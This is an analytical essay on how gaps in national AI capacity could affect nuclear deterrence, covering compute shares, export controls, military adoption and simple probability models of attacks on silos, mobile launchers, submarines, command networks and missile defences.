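
The table repeats SIPRI's stockpile estimates beside a short description of each state's AI capacity. Only the American and Chinese entries are based on comparable measurements.

| State | Nuclear stockpile | AI capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Domestic models from Sberbank and Yandex, well behind the leaders; cut off from American chips |
| United States | 3,700 | 72% of AI compute since 2022; the leading models |
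| China | 620 | About 10% of compute; the best open-weight model, about three months behind |
| France | 290 | Marginal share of large clusters; one well-known developer, Mistral |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Strong research, much of it at American-owned Google DeepMind |
| India | 190 | Large software industry; no leading model |
| Pakistan | 170 | Small AI industry; depends on foreign models and chips |
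| Israel | 90 | Strong chip design and military software; no leading general model |
| North Korea | 60 | No known advanced model; skilled hackers; sanctions on electronics imports |

The two rankings differ most for Russia, which has the largest arsenal but little AI near the frontier. The United States and Russia have nearly equal numbers of warheads but very unequal compute. The United States leads China in both, by roughly six to one in warheads and seven to one in compute. Israel, in contrast to Russia, has a small arsenal but armed forces that have made heavy use of AI in targeting.

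India and Pakistan have similar stockpiles, but India's economy is about ten times as large. India builds and launches its own imaging satellites, while Pakistan has relied largely on China for them. India's government had arranged subsidized access to about 38,000 AI processors by late 2025, about a third as many chips as Huawei has at Horinger. Neither country trains leading models, and both can download the same Chinese ones. So they differ mainly in satellites, engineers and money, and Pakistan can make up some of the difference with Chinese help. India also compares itself with China, which has about three times as many warheads and far more compute. Liu and Turobov profile the other seven nuclear-armed states but not Pakistan or North Korea, so evidence is thinnest for two of the smaller arsenals.

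### What narrows the gaps

The states that are furthest behind gain the most from open weights. Once Moonshot publishes a model, Pakistan can use it without paying to train it. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, attributes China's position partly to this openness, because other developers improve on what Chinese companies publish and the improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the American lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread on.

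Efficiency gains reduce the number of chips a state needs. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of training data. A model of that size runs on hardware that even a poor state could obtain. The largest open models still need racks of expensive chips, and a state that wants thousands of copies working at once needs many racks.

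States get some of this help without the provider's consent. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Chinese developers have relied on smuggled American chips, American chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the answers of American models, which they use as training material. Stealing a model's weights would help a state more, because it would have the finished model at once. But it would soon fall behind again, because the original developer would go on to train the next model.

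### What widens them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but until recently a Chinese company could still rent the same chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those countries include China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also restores licence requirements for other groups of countries, one of which includes Pakistan, though none includes India. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says it aims to treat remote access more like physical shipment (BIS, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American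 AI companies are cracking down as well.

Huawei cannot soon make up the shortfall. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these gaps would leave Huawei with about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent. The shortage also affects other states. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad, which leaves Russia with few places to buy chips openly.

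Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to build its own industry sooner. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects the gap in compute under looser and stricter controls. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud firms, the gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 by 2030, or to 3 to 1 if China's chip production grows well. With strict enforcement, the gap reaches 12 to 1 in 2027 and, by 2030, 17 to 1, or only 5 to 1 if Chinese production grows well. Chinese production could therefore matter as much as American policy by 2030, because strict enforcement with strong production leaves the same gap as the looser policy with weak production.

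Returns to scale also favour the leader. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, and revenue pays for chips and researchers. AI-assisted research could strengthen the effect. Parrack argues that, as models improve, more compute lets developers run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. These returns may diminish. If research speed rose only with the square root of compute, a sevenfold advantage in compute would make research about 2.6 times as fast. Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, and Rhodium identifies the central disagreement as whether models that build their own successors would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects.

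### Adoption and the measurement of a lead

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has long argued that inventing a military technology matters less than adopting it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he explains adoption by how much money a technology requires and how far an armed force must change its training, career paths and idea of its main task. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganize around it. Perry World House applies the same argument to AI, holding that military advantage comes more often from fitting a new capability into training, doctrine and routines than from inventing it, and expects that integration to take years.

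If that is right, the date on which a model appears is a poor measure of a military lead. Suppose that state A's models are L months ahead of B's, and that their armed forces take d_A and d_B months to bring a new model into routine use. A's lead in the field is then

L + d_B − d_A.

The Pentagon needed almost nine months to add ChatGPT and Grok to its unclassified portal. If a rival's laboratories were three months behind America's but its military needed only five months to add a new model, it would field models of equal quality about a month before the Americans. The five-month figure is hypothetical because China does not publish such delays.

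Even this formula leaves out integration, meaning how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and economy. Measuring it would require knowing how many units use a tool, whether they exercise with it, and whether commanders have changed their plans because of it. Outsiders can count cooling towers far more easily than they can learn these things. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have." Governments must therefore guess at the size of the gap, and their guesses can be wrong.

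China may do better on adoption than on compute. In written testimony to a congressional committee in 2026, Kyle Chan described China's policymakers and companies as more focused on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines than on reaching human-like general intelligence first. This is only indirect evidence about China's armed forces, because factories and armies adopt technology differently.

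The adoption argument is weakest for tasks done mostly with software. A team that looks for flaws in a rival's network can benefit from a better model within days, without retraining a whole service. Parrack's argument also weakens it, since a state with spare compute could deploy AI workers in its armed forces, and these might do some of the integration. Finding and destroying mobile missiles is closer to Horowitz's older cases. It requires satellites, analysts, communications and strike crews to work together quickly, so a state with the best model in the world could still be unable to do it.

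## How a technological lead could put nuclear forces at risk

To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, an attacker has to find the rival's weapons, track those that move, and destroy them before the rival can fire them. It can also try to cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, and to shoot down whatever the surviving forces launch. Glaser and Fetter (2016) call this strategy damage limitation in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side could devastate the other even after absorbing an attack.) In their account of how the strategy might be used against China, American forces would attack Chinese command systems and weapons on land and at sea, and missile defences would try to stop any warheads China still launched.

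AI could help with each of these steps, but it helps most where the attacker already collects more data than its analysts can examine, mainly in the search for mobile missiles. It helps much less where the obstacle is the noise of the ocean, the depth of a bunker or the time a missile takes to arrive.

### How many launchers survive

Suppose that the rival has N launchers. Let p now be the chance that the attacker locates any one of them in time, and q the chance that it destroys a launcher it has located. The attacker then destroys each launcher with probability pq, and the expected number of survivors is

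N(1 − pq).

If the fate of each launcher is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is

(pq)^N.

With 50 launchers, the results are as follows.

| pq | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% |

Destroying nine in ten of 50 launchers would be an extraordinary military feat, but it would leave five, and an attack with pq = 0.90 has almost no chance of destroying them all. Raising pq to 0.99 makes complete success more than a hundred times as likely, but this is hard because p and q would each have to be about 0.995. Small arsenals are much easier to eliminate. At pq = 0.95, the chance that nothing survives is 8 per cent against 50 launchers and 60 per cent against ten.

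A cautious government would want better odds than any in the table. If the harm from retaliation would be a thousand times the gain from attacking, an attack is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below 0.1 per cent. Against 50 launchers, this requires pq to be at least 0.99998, so that each launcher has at most one chance in 50,000 of escaping. This calculation assumes that one surviving missile would be as bad for the attacker as fifty, which not all strategists accept.

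Missile defence changes the odds considerably. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the defence stops each warhead with probability d, the chance that nothing arrives is

[1 − (1 − pq)(1 − d)]^N.

A defence that stops nine warheads in ten has only a 0.5 per cent chance of stopping all 50. Without a defence, an attack with pq = 0.9 has the same chance of destroying all 50 before they are launched. If the attacker has both, there is a 60 per cent chance that no warhead gets through.

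The assumption of independence matters even more, because one shared flaw can undo the protection that a large number of launchers gives. Suppose all 50 launchers report their positions over the same kind of radio. There is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker has broken its code and can read every message and destroy every launcher, and a 10 per cent chance that it can read nothing and destroys none. On average 5 launchers still survive, as in the first row of the table, but the chance of destroying all 50 is now 90 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

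The attacker can have a shared flaw too. If it uses one AI model to recognize launchers everywhere, a decoy that fools the model in one valley will probably fool it in the next. If the software estimates pq = 0.99, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival has deceived it and the true figure is 0.5, the expected number of surviving launchers rises from 0.5 to about 3. Most of that total comes from the case in which the software is wrong. The attacker can't settle the question by rehearsing against the real target, so a leader would have to stake the country on an untested estimate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, emphasized this problem in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

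### Silos and other fixed targets

For a weapon that doesn't move, p is close to one. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) recounts that American intelligence was already finding Soviet bases in the 1950s, when most strategists at RAND, the American research institute, thought the country was too large and secretive for this to be possible. American intelligence had debriefed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and it flew spy planes over Soviet airfields. From 1960, satellites photographed the whole country.

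Once an attacker knows where a missile silo is, the missile's main protection is the silo's concrete. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that accurate weapons have removed much of that protection. Their International Security policy brief based on the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives a warhead from an American submarine about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance today.

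An attacker can aim more than one warhead at each silo, which makes the difference larger than it looks. Two modern warheads would destroy a silo with a probability of 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent, if their failures were independent. In 1985, reaching the same probability would have taken 49 warheads. Lieber and Press consider a strike on 200 silos plausible. With two warheads aimed at each, two silos would survive on average, and there would be a 13 per cent chance that none survived. The assumption that failures are independent is again doubtful, since a fault in a guidance system could affect many warheads at once.

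Lieber and Press attribute the improvement to better missile guidance and more precise submarine navigation. Modern AI contributed little to it. A state can therefore have accurate missiles even if it is behind in AI, and a lead in AI adds little here beyond faster planning.

Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted the figures on accuracy but questioned how much they mattered. In one of two critical letters to *Physics and Society*, an American Physical Society newsletter, they pointed out that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos. That objection has weakened since 2018, because China has built about 320 silos in three northern fields.

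Lieber and Press replied that mobile forces also depend on fixed sites. Many states keep their aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and command them from hardened bunkers. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) adds that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles from their peacetime locations. A surprise attack might therefore catch many of them there, although an attack late in a crisis, when dispersal is most likely, might not.

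Lieber and Press argue that counterforce could be extraordinarily valuable if North Korea began to threaten or use nuclear weapons in a war it was losing, because the United States could then destroy the rest of its arsenal. Greater accuracy also makes such an attack easier to contemplate. An attacker can sometimes use a low-yield nuclear weapon, or even a conventional one, where it would once have needed a large nuclear explosion, and fallout from large explosions could drift over South Korea, an American ally. North Korea is poor evidence about Russia or China, however, because its few launchers and weak air defences make it the easiest target among the states the United States might fight.

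### Missiles on trucks

The best-known attempt to destroy mobile missiles failed. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without confirming that they had destroyed any. Many analysts have concluded that mobile missiles are nearly invulnerable.

Long and Green think the Scud hunt is a bad precedent for hunting mobile nuclear missiles. Before the war, nobody had mapped the launch sites and hiding places. Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. Pilots flew cautiously because the Scuds were inaccurate and carried conventional warheads. A Scud is less than half the weight of the Soviet SS-25, a nuclear missile whose launcher weighed over 100 tons and could use only certain roads. And the coalition attacked with fighter-bombers, whereas a nuclear warhead can destroy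 a launcher even if the attacker doesn't know exactly where it is.

The argument about mapping is convincing, since a state can study a rival's missile force for years before any war. The argument about communications is less convincing, because a nuclear-armed state can also use couriers and landlines if it accepts slower orders and less control. A state that knows the same history might do that.

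Long and Green's alternative precedent is the American effort against Soviet mobile missiles. In July 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to target them, with an official requirement to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Intelligence agencies tried to locate the missiles by intercepting radio messages, including those between the launcher and its convoy of fuel, command and security vehicles. Once analysts knew where a numbered site was, they could locate a convoy from a message that it had arrived there. The Air Force also worked on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready.

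This history shows that the search was serious and had some success, but not how much, because most of the records are secret. The declassified history of the National Security Agency has two blacked-out pages on the subject. Even the official goal fell far short of a disarming strike, since it would have left between 12 and 25 of 50 launchers.

A located truck doesn't stay located. If it can drive in any direction at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, the attacker has to cover an area of

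π(vt)².

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher is moving at 40 kilometres an hour. If analysts need 20 minutes to recognize it and pass on its position, and an attacking missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within about 3,500 square kilometres. Software that cut the 20 minutes to one would reduce the area to about 1,300. The attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover that area, but nearly all of it would be due to the missile's flight time. To reduce it much further, the attacker would have to fire from closer, correct the missile's aim in flight or predict where the truck is going. Terrain makes prediction easier because heavy launchers mostly keep to roads. The owner can respond by driving faster, since doubling the speed quadruples the area.

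AI does well at recognition and prediction, and Winter-Levy calls the search for nuclear launchers a classic problem of recognizing patterns in a large body of data. The United States probably already has more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides images for training AI to recognize them. He thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker must search by orders of magnitude.

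The supply of data has grown as well. Since 1991 the United States has acquired stealthy drones that stay aloft for long periods, a system that combines intercepts from ground, air and space within moments, and ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks. Bracken calls the result "high touch" reconnaissance, in which many kinds of sensor, including drone video, hacked computers and tracked mobile phones, observe a target repeatedly. He doubts that any one kind would be enough, and expects that AI will be needed to direct the sensors and combine their data.

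Carr and MacDonald complained that accounts like these list improvements for the side that searches and omit those for the side that hides. MacDonald then tested one important case, radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021). He designed several groups of satellites and simulated how often each group would detect moving launchers. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and assigned the attacker's warheads to cover the area where it might be. Tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and the system would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

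The price is most likely to be out of date, since launches have become cheaper and companies now build satellites by the thousand. MacDonald also found that several countermeasures work against the radars and are either cheap or already available, so he judged such satellites unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or move the real ones when few satellites are overhead. Jamming or destroying satellites is more provocative, but possible in a war.

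AI can also help states hide their forces. Lalwani cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that states could use AI to design better deceptions and so offset some of what rivals gain from better surveillance. A weaker state has an advantage because it only has to create doubt. It doesn't need to match the attacker's models if chicken wire and plywood are enough to confuse them. But it does need to know roughly what its rival can detect, and some states may not. Bracken considers Pakistan and North Korea slow to appreciate how far tracking has improved.

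MacDonald studied radar from space, not the drones, intercepts and ground sensors that Long and Green describe, so his results do not refute theirs. In a small country with weak air defences, a drone can watch a road for hours, and a lead in AI could greatly increase the number of launchers an attacker finds. Drones have much more difficulty entering Chinese or Russian airspace, so an attacker there would depend more on satellites and intercepts, and probably could not come close to pq = 0.99.

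### Submarines

Most experts think nuclear weapons are most secure on submarines. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar only listens, while active sonar sends out pulses and listens for echoes. Those pulses also reveal the searcher. In his letter to the same newsletter, Alvin Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, objected that Lieber and Press had shown no significant threat to missile submarines. He argued that none was likely under the known laws of physics.

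Submarines have been vulnerable before. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet missile submarines were noisy and had to enter the Atlantic to bring American cities within range. Most passed through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States had laid microphones on the seabed to pick up sound from the deep sound channel, a layer of water that carries sound for hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones showed roughly where a submarine was, and a quiet American attack submarine then followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing. Lieber and Press say that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

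This advantage shrank in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union introduced longer-range missiles. Its submarines could then stay near home, in waters that the Soviet navy defended and that were too shallow for the deep sound channel. The United States kept hunting them with towed sonar and taps on Soviet undersea cables. Long and Green quote an admiral who, as commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, felt confident he could seriously damage the Soviet submarine force at short notice. Neither he nor Long and Green claim that the United States could have destroyed all of it.

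*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why this success would be difficult to repeat. Russia and China still keep their missile submarines near home, protected by aircraft, ships and attack submarines. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only 50 by late 2022, and in a war it would also need them for many other tasks. Submarines have become quieter and the sea noisier. Passive sonar seems to be losing range despite better processing, because any program that detects fainter sounds also produces more false alarms. Stefanick expects new sensors to favour the defender, because they are easier to install and maintain in a country's own waters than off a distant enemy's coast. He thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

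Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing the technologies that supposedly threaten submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Sanchez finds that the only one that improves detection is AI processing of passive sonar output, calls the gain evolutionary, and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

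A hypothetical example shows the effect of an evolutionary gain. Suppose a sensor can hear a submarine 10 kilometres away and the submarine has 30 million square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Covering that area takes about 95,000 sensors. If AI increases their range by a fifth, the number falls to about 66,000. This is a real saving, but the searching state still has to build and power the sensors and keep the enemy from removing them. The seas where China and Russia keep their submarines are far smaller and would need fewer sensors, but those two states can also destroy sensors most easily there.

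Some researchers disagree. An article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that submarines will no longer move undetected as AI combines data from drones and new sensors. *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, by Chen in the *South China Morning Post*, reports on a Chinese defence-industry study that produced that figure. Even if the figure applied to missile submarines on patrol, it would matter less than it seems to. With four at sea, there would still be a 19 per cent chance that at least one survived, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

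The same calculation gives a higher risk for the United Kingdom, whose only nuclear forces are missile submarines, often with just one on patrol. When N is one, the chance of losing everything at sea is pq. So far, finding that submarine seems to be extremely hard. A witness who had hunted Britain's Vanguard-class submarines in exercises told a UK parliamentary committee that they were "disappointingly quiet".

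### Command networks

An attacker does not have to destroy missiles if it can block the order to launch them. Blocking the order would also disable every launcher at once, so having more launchers would not help. Suppose that an attack on 50 launchers has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one (pq = 0.9), so the chance of no retaliation is 0.5 per cent. If a cyberattack also has a 20 per cent chance of permanently cutting every launcher off from launch orders, the chance of no retaliation rises to about 20 per cent.

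There is a possible precedent from the 1980s. Long and Green cite a report that American intelligence found a weakness that would have let the United States stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently fixed the weakness later. If the report is right, one of the best-protected networks in the world had a serious flaw for some time.

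AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, so this is probably the step where progress in AI could have the most sudden effect. It is also the hardest to assess, because outsiders don't know the networks or the tools that governments have for attacking them. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, but lists several obstacles. Nuclear-armed states can use AI to look for flaws in their own networks. An attacker would probably need prolonged access, which increases the risk of discovery. It would also have to test its malware on a copy of a system it only partly knows.

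States have also built their command systems to survive failures. American nuclear command and control has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. AI is little help against these bunkers because an attacker who knows exactly where one is may still be unable to destroy it with a direct hit.

Some arrangements allow retaliation even after the leaders are dead. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to ensure a response if its leadership was destroyed. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. The delay could still help an attacker that needs another hour to find the remaining missile trucks.

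### Interceptors on the ground and in orbit

A defence against intercontinental missiles has less than half an hour to detect the launches, predict where the warheads will go and hit them. AI can speed up the first two tasks. It might also help distinguish warheads from decoys, which is among the hardest problems in missile defence because lightweight decoys travel through space just like warheads. But an AI program needs examples to learn from, and the only realistic ones come from the rival's own missile tests, in which the rival can hide its decoys or show misleading ones. Winter-Levy judges that most experts think the attacker retains the advantage.

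A defender can avoid the decoy problem by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The interceptor has to be close by, which for missiles deep inside Russia or China means in orbit overhead. Space-based interceptors are the most disputed part of Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump announced in January 2025. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), a September report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, estimates how many interceptors the United States would need.

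Most interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. To have one within reach of each missile, the defender needs roughly

S = n × 4R² sin L / (vw + r)²

in orbit. Here n is the number of missiles launched together, R the Earth's radius, L the northernmost latitude to cover, v the interceptor's speed and r the radius of the launch area. The window, w, is the time during which interception is useful, minus the time the defender takes to detect the launch and release an interceptor. The formula compares the area of the band that the satellites patrol with the area that one interceptor can reach.

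For example, China's densest silo field, near Hami, has 110 silos within a radius of 25 kilometres. Lair and colleagues assume that its missiles burn for 190 seconds. If the defender needs 30 seconds to react, an interceptor that travels at 4 kilometres a second can cover 640 kilometres in the remaining 160 seconds. The defender then needs about 248 interceptors in orbit for every missile, or more than 27,000 in total. The table shows their results for the same speed and reaction time.

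| Missiles launched | Time available before reaction | Interceptors | Initial cost | Yearly upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean, mobile | 100 seconds | 5,646 | $24.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 Chinese, in silos | 190 seconds | 27,319 | $117.7 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmats, in silos | 345 seconds | 2,646 | $11.4 billion | $2.3 billion |

The Russian case looks cheap because it allows interception up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when most of the warheads are already on their way. The North Korean case uses a fast-burning missile that the country may not have yet. The cost estimates are also low because they assume $1.3 million per interceptor before launch costs, while the United States pays nearly $30 million for an existing ship-launched interceptor. The interceptor counts allow for only one interceptor per missile, so a second shot would double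 them. For comparison, Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites.

AI affects this model mainly through the reaction time. Lair and colleagues include a case with a 15-second reaction time, which assumes better sensing and highly automated command. Compared with a 30-second reaction time, this reduces the number of interceptors needed by 32 per cent in the North Korean case, 16 per cent in the Chinese one and 9 per cent in the Russian one. It also leaves a person almost no time to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch by mistake.

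China could cancel this gain many times over by building missiles that burn for 100 seconds instead of 190. By the formula, the defence would then need about 130,000 interceptors for the Hami field at a 30-second reaction time. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that such a missile would need to be only 5 per cent heavier. Lair and colleagues conclude that space-based interceptors are a poor choice for American security, and their numbers support this for a defence against a full attack.

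A missile defence would need fewer interceptors after a first strike, because the number required is proportional to the number of missiles launched together. If an American attack had already destroyed 90 per cent of the Hami silos, about 2,700 interceptors, a quarter of the size of Starlink, would be enough for the 11 missiles left on average. The defence could still fail if more missiles survived than the attacker expected, or if China attacked the satellites first. But China might see a system of this size as better suited to intercepting the missiles that survived an American attack than to stopping a Chinese first strike.

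### How much retaliation is enough

China long accepted more risk than a policy of assured retaliation would allow. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) built a simplified model of hypothetical nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, he found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured". He infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

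An earlier article, Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), describes the reasoning behind this standard. China relied on "first-strike uncertainty", which means keeping an attacker from being confident that it could destroy the whole arsenal. On this view, the attacker's doubt matters more than the number of missiles that would survive. A chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), places the idea at the optimistic end of a range of opinion, among analysts who hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

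Neither superpower attacked China in those years, which is consistent with Wu's theory. But this is weak evidence, because Washington in 2000 had little to gain from a nuclear war with China, whatever its odds of success. The recent growth of China's arsenal also suggests that its leaders may no longer be satisfied with the old standard.

American strategists disagree about whether destroying most of an enemy's arsenal is worth much. Supporters of mutual assured destruction say it is worth very little, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is vastly different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. Winter-Levy notes that the first view dominates among academics, while the second has long been American government policy.

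The two camps are in effect using different formulas. Someone who thinks any retaliation is intolerable cares about (pq)^N, the chance of destroying all N launchers, which stays near zero until tracking and destruction are almost perfect. Someone who wants to limit damage cares about N(1 − pq), the expected number of surviving launchers, which falls with every launcher found. AI is much more likely to reduce the number of survivors than to make a completely successful strike likely. If it raised pq from 0.5 to 0.8 against 50 launchers, the expected survivors would fall from 25 to 10, but the chance of destroying all 50 would still be only about one in 70,000.

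Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead could undo mutual assured destruction altogether. Given the obstacles at sea and in missile defence, this seems unlikely if progress is gradual, but more plausible if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open temporary windows of vulnerability, though they expect leaders to hesitate and armed forces to need time to turn a breakthrough into a plan they trust. The American advantage over Soviet submarines was such a window and lasted for years.

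How quickly a rival can respond also depends on what it can observe. A state can improve the software that analyses the images and signals it already collects without any change visible from outside, so a rival might not learn that its own missile-carrying trucks had become easier to find. The rival would have much more warning of a network of undersea sensors or thousands of interceptors in orbit, because these take years to build.

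## How states that feel vulnerable respond

A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can make them harder to destroy or prepare to fire them sooner. Weapons that are harder to destroy let leaders wait in a crisis, while plans to fire sooner leave them less time to decide. Most nuclear-armed states combine several of the main responses listed in the table.

| Response | How it preserves the threat of retaliation | Effect in a crisis |
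|---|---|---|
| More warheads | Some are more likely to survive | Less pressure to fire early, though the rival may build more too |
| Mobility and concealment | The attacker cannot find every launcher | Leaders can wait, but missiles leaving their bases may look like preparation for an attack |
| Hardened silos and tunnels | The attacker needs more or better weapons | Leaders can wait if the shelters are strong enough |
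| Decoys and deception | The attacker wastes weapons or distrusts its own data | Leaders can wait if the rival knows it may be wrong |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | Leaders have minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a war |
| Delegated launch authority | Officers can retaliate if the leaders are dead | More people could start a war by mistake or without permission |
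| Automated retaliation | A machine can act if the leaders are dead | People may have no time to correct an error |
| New delivery systems | Warheads avoid missile defences | Depends on the weapon's speed and target |
| Threats of early nuclear use | The rival hesitates to attack at all | A small war can quickly become nuclear |

The more dangerous responses are often quicker to adopt. A fleet of quiet submarines takes decades to build, but a government can delegate launch authority over the weapons it already has or threaten to use them early. A state that quickly falls behind therefore has reason to start with measures that shorten decision time.

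### Surviving the attack

Wu lists four ways to make retaliation certain even after a surprise attack in peacetime. A state can build so many weapons that some will survive, keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea, keep missiles in silos ready to launch on warning, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. States rarely keep their mobile missiles moving constantly, and the missiles are conspicuous when they leave their garrisons. When Wu wrote in 2013, a launch unit for China's DF-21 missile included six service trucks and could fire only from sites surveyed beforehand.

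Extra launchers help a great deal unless they all share a flaw. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, a state that goes from 50 launchers to 100 cuts its chance of losing them all from 8 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

A state can deceive a rival's AI by manipulating the data it learns from. If the state knows that its rival is training software on its missile exercises, it can hold some exercises that follow a false pattern, so that the software learns to look in the wrong places. But hidden missiles deter an attack only if the attacker suspects that they exist. If the software wrongly reports that it has found every launcher, the attacker may strike, and the state will then retaliate with the missiles the software missed. So a state can benefit from letting its rival know that it uses decoys, while keeping secret which launchers are real. Deceiving a rival's early-warning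 system is much more dangerous, because false data there could look like an incoming attack.

### Firing sooner

Launch on warning depends on the warning being right. Suppose that the chance of a real attack in any year is a, that the warning system always detects one, and that the system also produces f convincing false alarms a year. The chance that any particular alarm is real is then about

a / (a + f).

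If a real attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year and a false alarm comes once a decade, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, about 9 per cent would be real, and a government that always fired on warning would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. A real attack is more likely in a severe crisis, so leaders would have better grounds to believe an alarm, but they would also be more likely to believe a false one.

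Delegating launch authority protects a state against an attack that kills its leaders or cuts their communications. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system combined delegation with automation. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), officials first had to activate the system, which then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

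This design was less dangerous than launch on warning in one respect, because it required an actual explosion. It could also have calmed a crisis, since leaders who trusted it had less need to fire before they were sure. A person would still have made the final decision, though with little information. A fully automated system would remove that person. It might misread its sensors, an enemy might hack it, and it could act too fast for anyone to prevent a launch, which would be irreversible. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger of speed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, though the market recovered.

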